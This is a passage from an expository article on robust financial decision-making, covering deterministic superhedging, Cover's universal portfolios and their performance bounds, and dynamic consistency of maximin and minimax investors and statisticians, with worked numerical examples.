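*A Guaranteed Deterministic Approach to Superhedging* (Smirnov, 2019) lets each day's range depend on the price history, so the range can, for example, widen after a large move. The paper also allows limits on what the trader may hold. If she may hold at most 0.4 of a share, covering the one-day call costs 15 instead of 11.11, and if she may hold none, it costs 25. For an American option, which the buyer can exercise early, each day the seller needs the larger of the payout if the buyer exercises now and the amount from the recursion.

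The ranges must not allow a certain profit. If tomorrow's price were certain to be between 101 and 125, the trader could buy shares on credit without limit and profit every time, and the equation would have no finite answer. The ranges must also be bounded. If the price could go anywhere from zero upwards, the only certain cover for a call would be to buy the whole share for 100 dollars. But the price may still jump outside the assumed range. If the share opens at 150 tomorrow, above that range, the trader has 38.89 dollars and owes 50. Kolokoltsov accepts that requiring bounds is a weakness and suggests treating large jumps separately.

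She may also price herself out of the market by insisting on certainty. If every price from 80 to 125 were equally likely, the call would pay 6.94 on average, so a rival who accepted some risk could sell it for 8 and expect a profit. Smirnov (2022), in *A guaranteed deterministic approach to superhedging*, proves under very general conditions that, when trading is unrestricted, the sure cover never costs more in a probabilistic model than in the deterministic one. It can cost less when the probabilistic model gives no probability to some of the prices in the range. For example, if prices above 110 have no probability, a cover of 6.67 is enough.

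### Keeping up with the best fixed mix

A trader who cannot name any price limits can still have a guarantee if she measures her result against other investors' results instead of in dollars. In *Universal Portfolios* (1991), the information theorist Thomas Cover used the best constantly rebalanced portfolio as his benchmark. Such a portfolio keeps the same fraction of its value in each asset by selling a little of whatever has risen and buying a little of whatever has fallen.

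A trader can profit from volatility alone by rebalancing. Suppose she can hold cash and a share that doubles one day and halves the next. If she holds only one of them for 20 days, she ends where she started. If she rebalances daily to keep half her money in each, she multiplies her money by 1.5 one day and by 0.75 the next, which is 1.125 every two days, so after 20 days she has about 3.25 times as much.

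She knows only in hindsight that half was the best fraction. Cover's universal portfolio splits the money evenly among all the possible mixes, from all cash to all shares, and rebalances each one separately. Her final wealth is the average over all the mixes, here 2.34 times her starting money, or 72% of what she would have ended with using the best mix.

With two assets, the universal portfolio ends with at least 1/(*n* + 1) of the best mix's wealth after *n* days, whatever the prices do. Let the best mix put a fraction *b*\* in the first asset. A mix with a smaller fraction *b* holds *b*/*b*\* as much of the first asset and more of the second, so each day it keeps at least *b*/*b*\* of the best mix's growth factor, and after *n* days at least (*b*/*b*\*)ⁿ. Averaging this over all *b* below *b*\*, and doing the same for the mixes above it, gives

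*b*\*/(*n* + 1) + (1 − *b*\*)/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 1).

For 20 days the bound is 1/21, or 4.8%, far below the 72% in the example. Cover and Ordentlich (1996) raised it to 1/(2√(*n* + 1)) by giving more money to the extreme mixes. Under both bounds, the average daily shortfall in growth tends to zero, but slowly. With 250 trading days a year, Cover's original bound limits the shortfall to 1 percentage point a year only after about 1,270 years.

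Results on actual prices are much better than the bound. Cover tested two volatile shares, Iroquois Brands and Kin Ark, over 22 years. One rose about ninefold and the other about fourfold, while the best fixed mix would have grown about 74-fold and the universal portfolio a little under 40-fold. A pair of volatile shares that both did well is about the most favourable case for rebalancing, and these figures leave out trading costs.

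Blum and Kalai (1999) showed that trading costs hardly weaken the guarantee. If buying costs a fraction *k* of the amount bought, the bound for two assets becomes 1/((1 + *k*)*n* + 1), provided the benchmark pays the same costs. But those costs reduce what the benchmark earns. Suppose a share with no trend moves up or down by 2% a day and an investor keeps half her money in it. Rebalancing daily earns her about 0.005% a day and requires moving about 0.5% of her wealth from one asset to the other. If moving a dollar costs a cent, the cost cancels the gain. At a tenth of a cent, she keeps 90% of the gain. She can also rebalance every four days, when the typical move is twice as large. Each rebalancing then earns four times as much and costs twice as much, so even at a cent per dollar she keeps half the gain.

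### Plans that the trader later abandons

A maximin investor with several priors may abandon her plan when she learns something new, just as the person betting on Ellsberg's urn would have if she had learned that the ball was not yellow. An investor who updates a single prior by Bayes' rule has no reason to abandon her plan.

Suppose a company will report good or bad news tomorrow, each with probability one half. After the report, the trader can buy one share, which will gain or lose 10 dollars. She has two theories about the price and no probabilities for them. Under the momentum theory, the price keeps moving in the direction of the news, and under the overreaction theory, it moves back.

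| Theory | Chance of a gain after good news | Chance of a gain after bad news | Average result of buying after any news | Average result of buying only after good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 80% | 40% | +2 | +3 |
| Overreaction | 40% | 80% | +2 | −1 |

The trader's maximin plan today is to buy whatever the news, since that earns her 2 dollars on average under either theory. Suppose the news tomorrow is good. Under the worse theory, the share then has a 40% chance of gaining, for an average loss of 2 dollars, so she does not buy. If the news is bad, she does not buy either, because the other theory then implies an average loss. She is therefore certain to abandon the plan she thought best, and she earns nothing. The plan worked because each theory's losses after one kind of news were offset by its gains after the other, and she loses that hedge once she learns the news.

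*Recursive Multiple-Priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) gives a condition that prevents this. The set of priors must be "rectangular", meaning that it contains every combination of a belief about the news, a belief about what follows good news and a belief about what follows bad news. To meet the condition, the trader would have to add a prior that gives the share a 40% chance of gaining after either kind of news. Buying regardless of the news then has a worst-case average of −2, so she plans from the start to stay out and does not change her mind tomorrow. The hedger of the option meets the condition automatically because nature picks each day's price afresh from that day's range, which is why working backwards gives her the right answer.

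Rectangularity makes the trader consistent by making her more pessimistic. Neither of her theories implies that the share does badly after both kinds of news, and she loses 2 dollars on average by allowing for that possibility. If she trusts her two theories, she would do better to place a binding order today.

In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, Lim and Park (2026) study the same problem for statisticians who use minimax rules. Such a statistician cannot simply update her priors. If she admits every possible distribution, and the data could have arisen in any state of the world, she learns nothing from updating because it leaves her with every possible distribution again.

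They instead ask what someone would have to believe, after seeing the data, for the minimax choice to be right. One example, from earlier work by Jörg Stoye, compares two treatments. Of 1,000 patients on the first, 550 recover. Of 100 patients on the second, 99 recover. For each treatment, the minimax-regret rule subtracts half the number of patients from the number of recoveries. This gives 50 for the first and 49 for the second, so the rule chooses the first. Only priors under which the two recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points justify the rule. The data show a difference of 44 points with a standard error of about 2, so hardly anyone would stick to the rule after seeing them.

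The example is extreme, since the rule assumes that patients are assigned by fair coin flips, which would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. But in Lim and Park's simulations with 1,000 patients, the rule and an ordinary significance test disagree often enough to matter, particularly when recovery rates are close to 0 or 100%.

Their remedy is for the decision-maker to predict how she will choose after each possible result and plan accordingly. She needs one probability distribution for the data she might see, and a set of beliefs for each possible result, such as a confidence region. She judges a plan by its worst case after each result, averaged over the results. In the news example, buying after any news then has a value of −2, so the trader stays out, as she does with a rectangular set. The method suits someone who knows roughly what data to expect but not what process produces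 them. It is less useful to a trader who is mainly unsure about the data themselves, which are the prices she will see.

Instead of requiring consistency, an investor can commit to a target at the start. *Path-Space Robust Bayesian Portfolio Selection* (Au, 2026) studies an investor who learns a share's average return from its price while an adversary distorts the distribution of prices and incurs a penalty that rises with the distortion. She chooses a target for her final wealth once, at the start, and tries to end close to it. The plan remains optimal at every later date as long as she keeps that target.

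Her holding is always smaller than that of an investor who trusts the model, and it shrinks towards zero when her wealth is far from the target. The trusting investor instead buys more the further she falls behind. If the trusting investor is sure she knows the share's average return, and it differs from that of cash, the worst-case loss of her strategy is infinite however small the ambiguity. An investor who never traded would at worst miss the target by the gap she started with.
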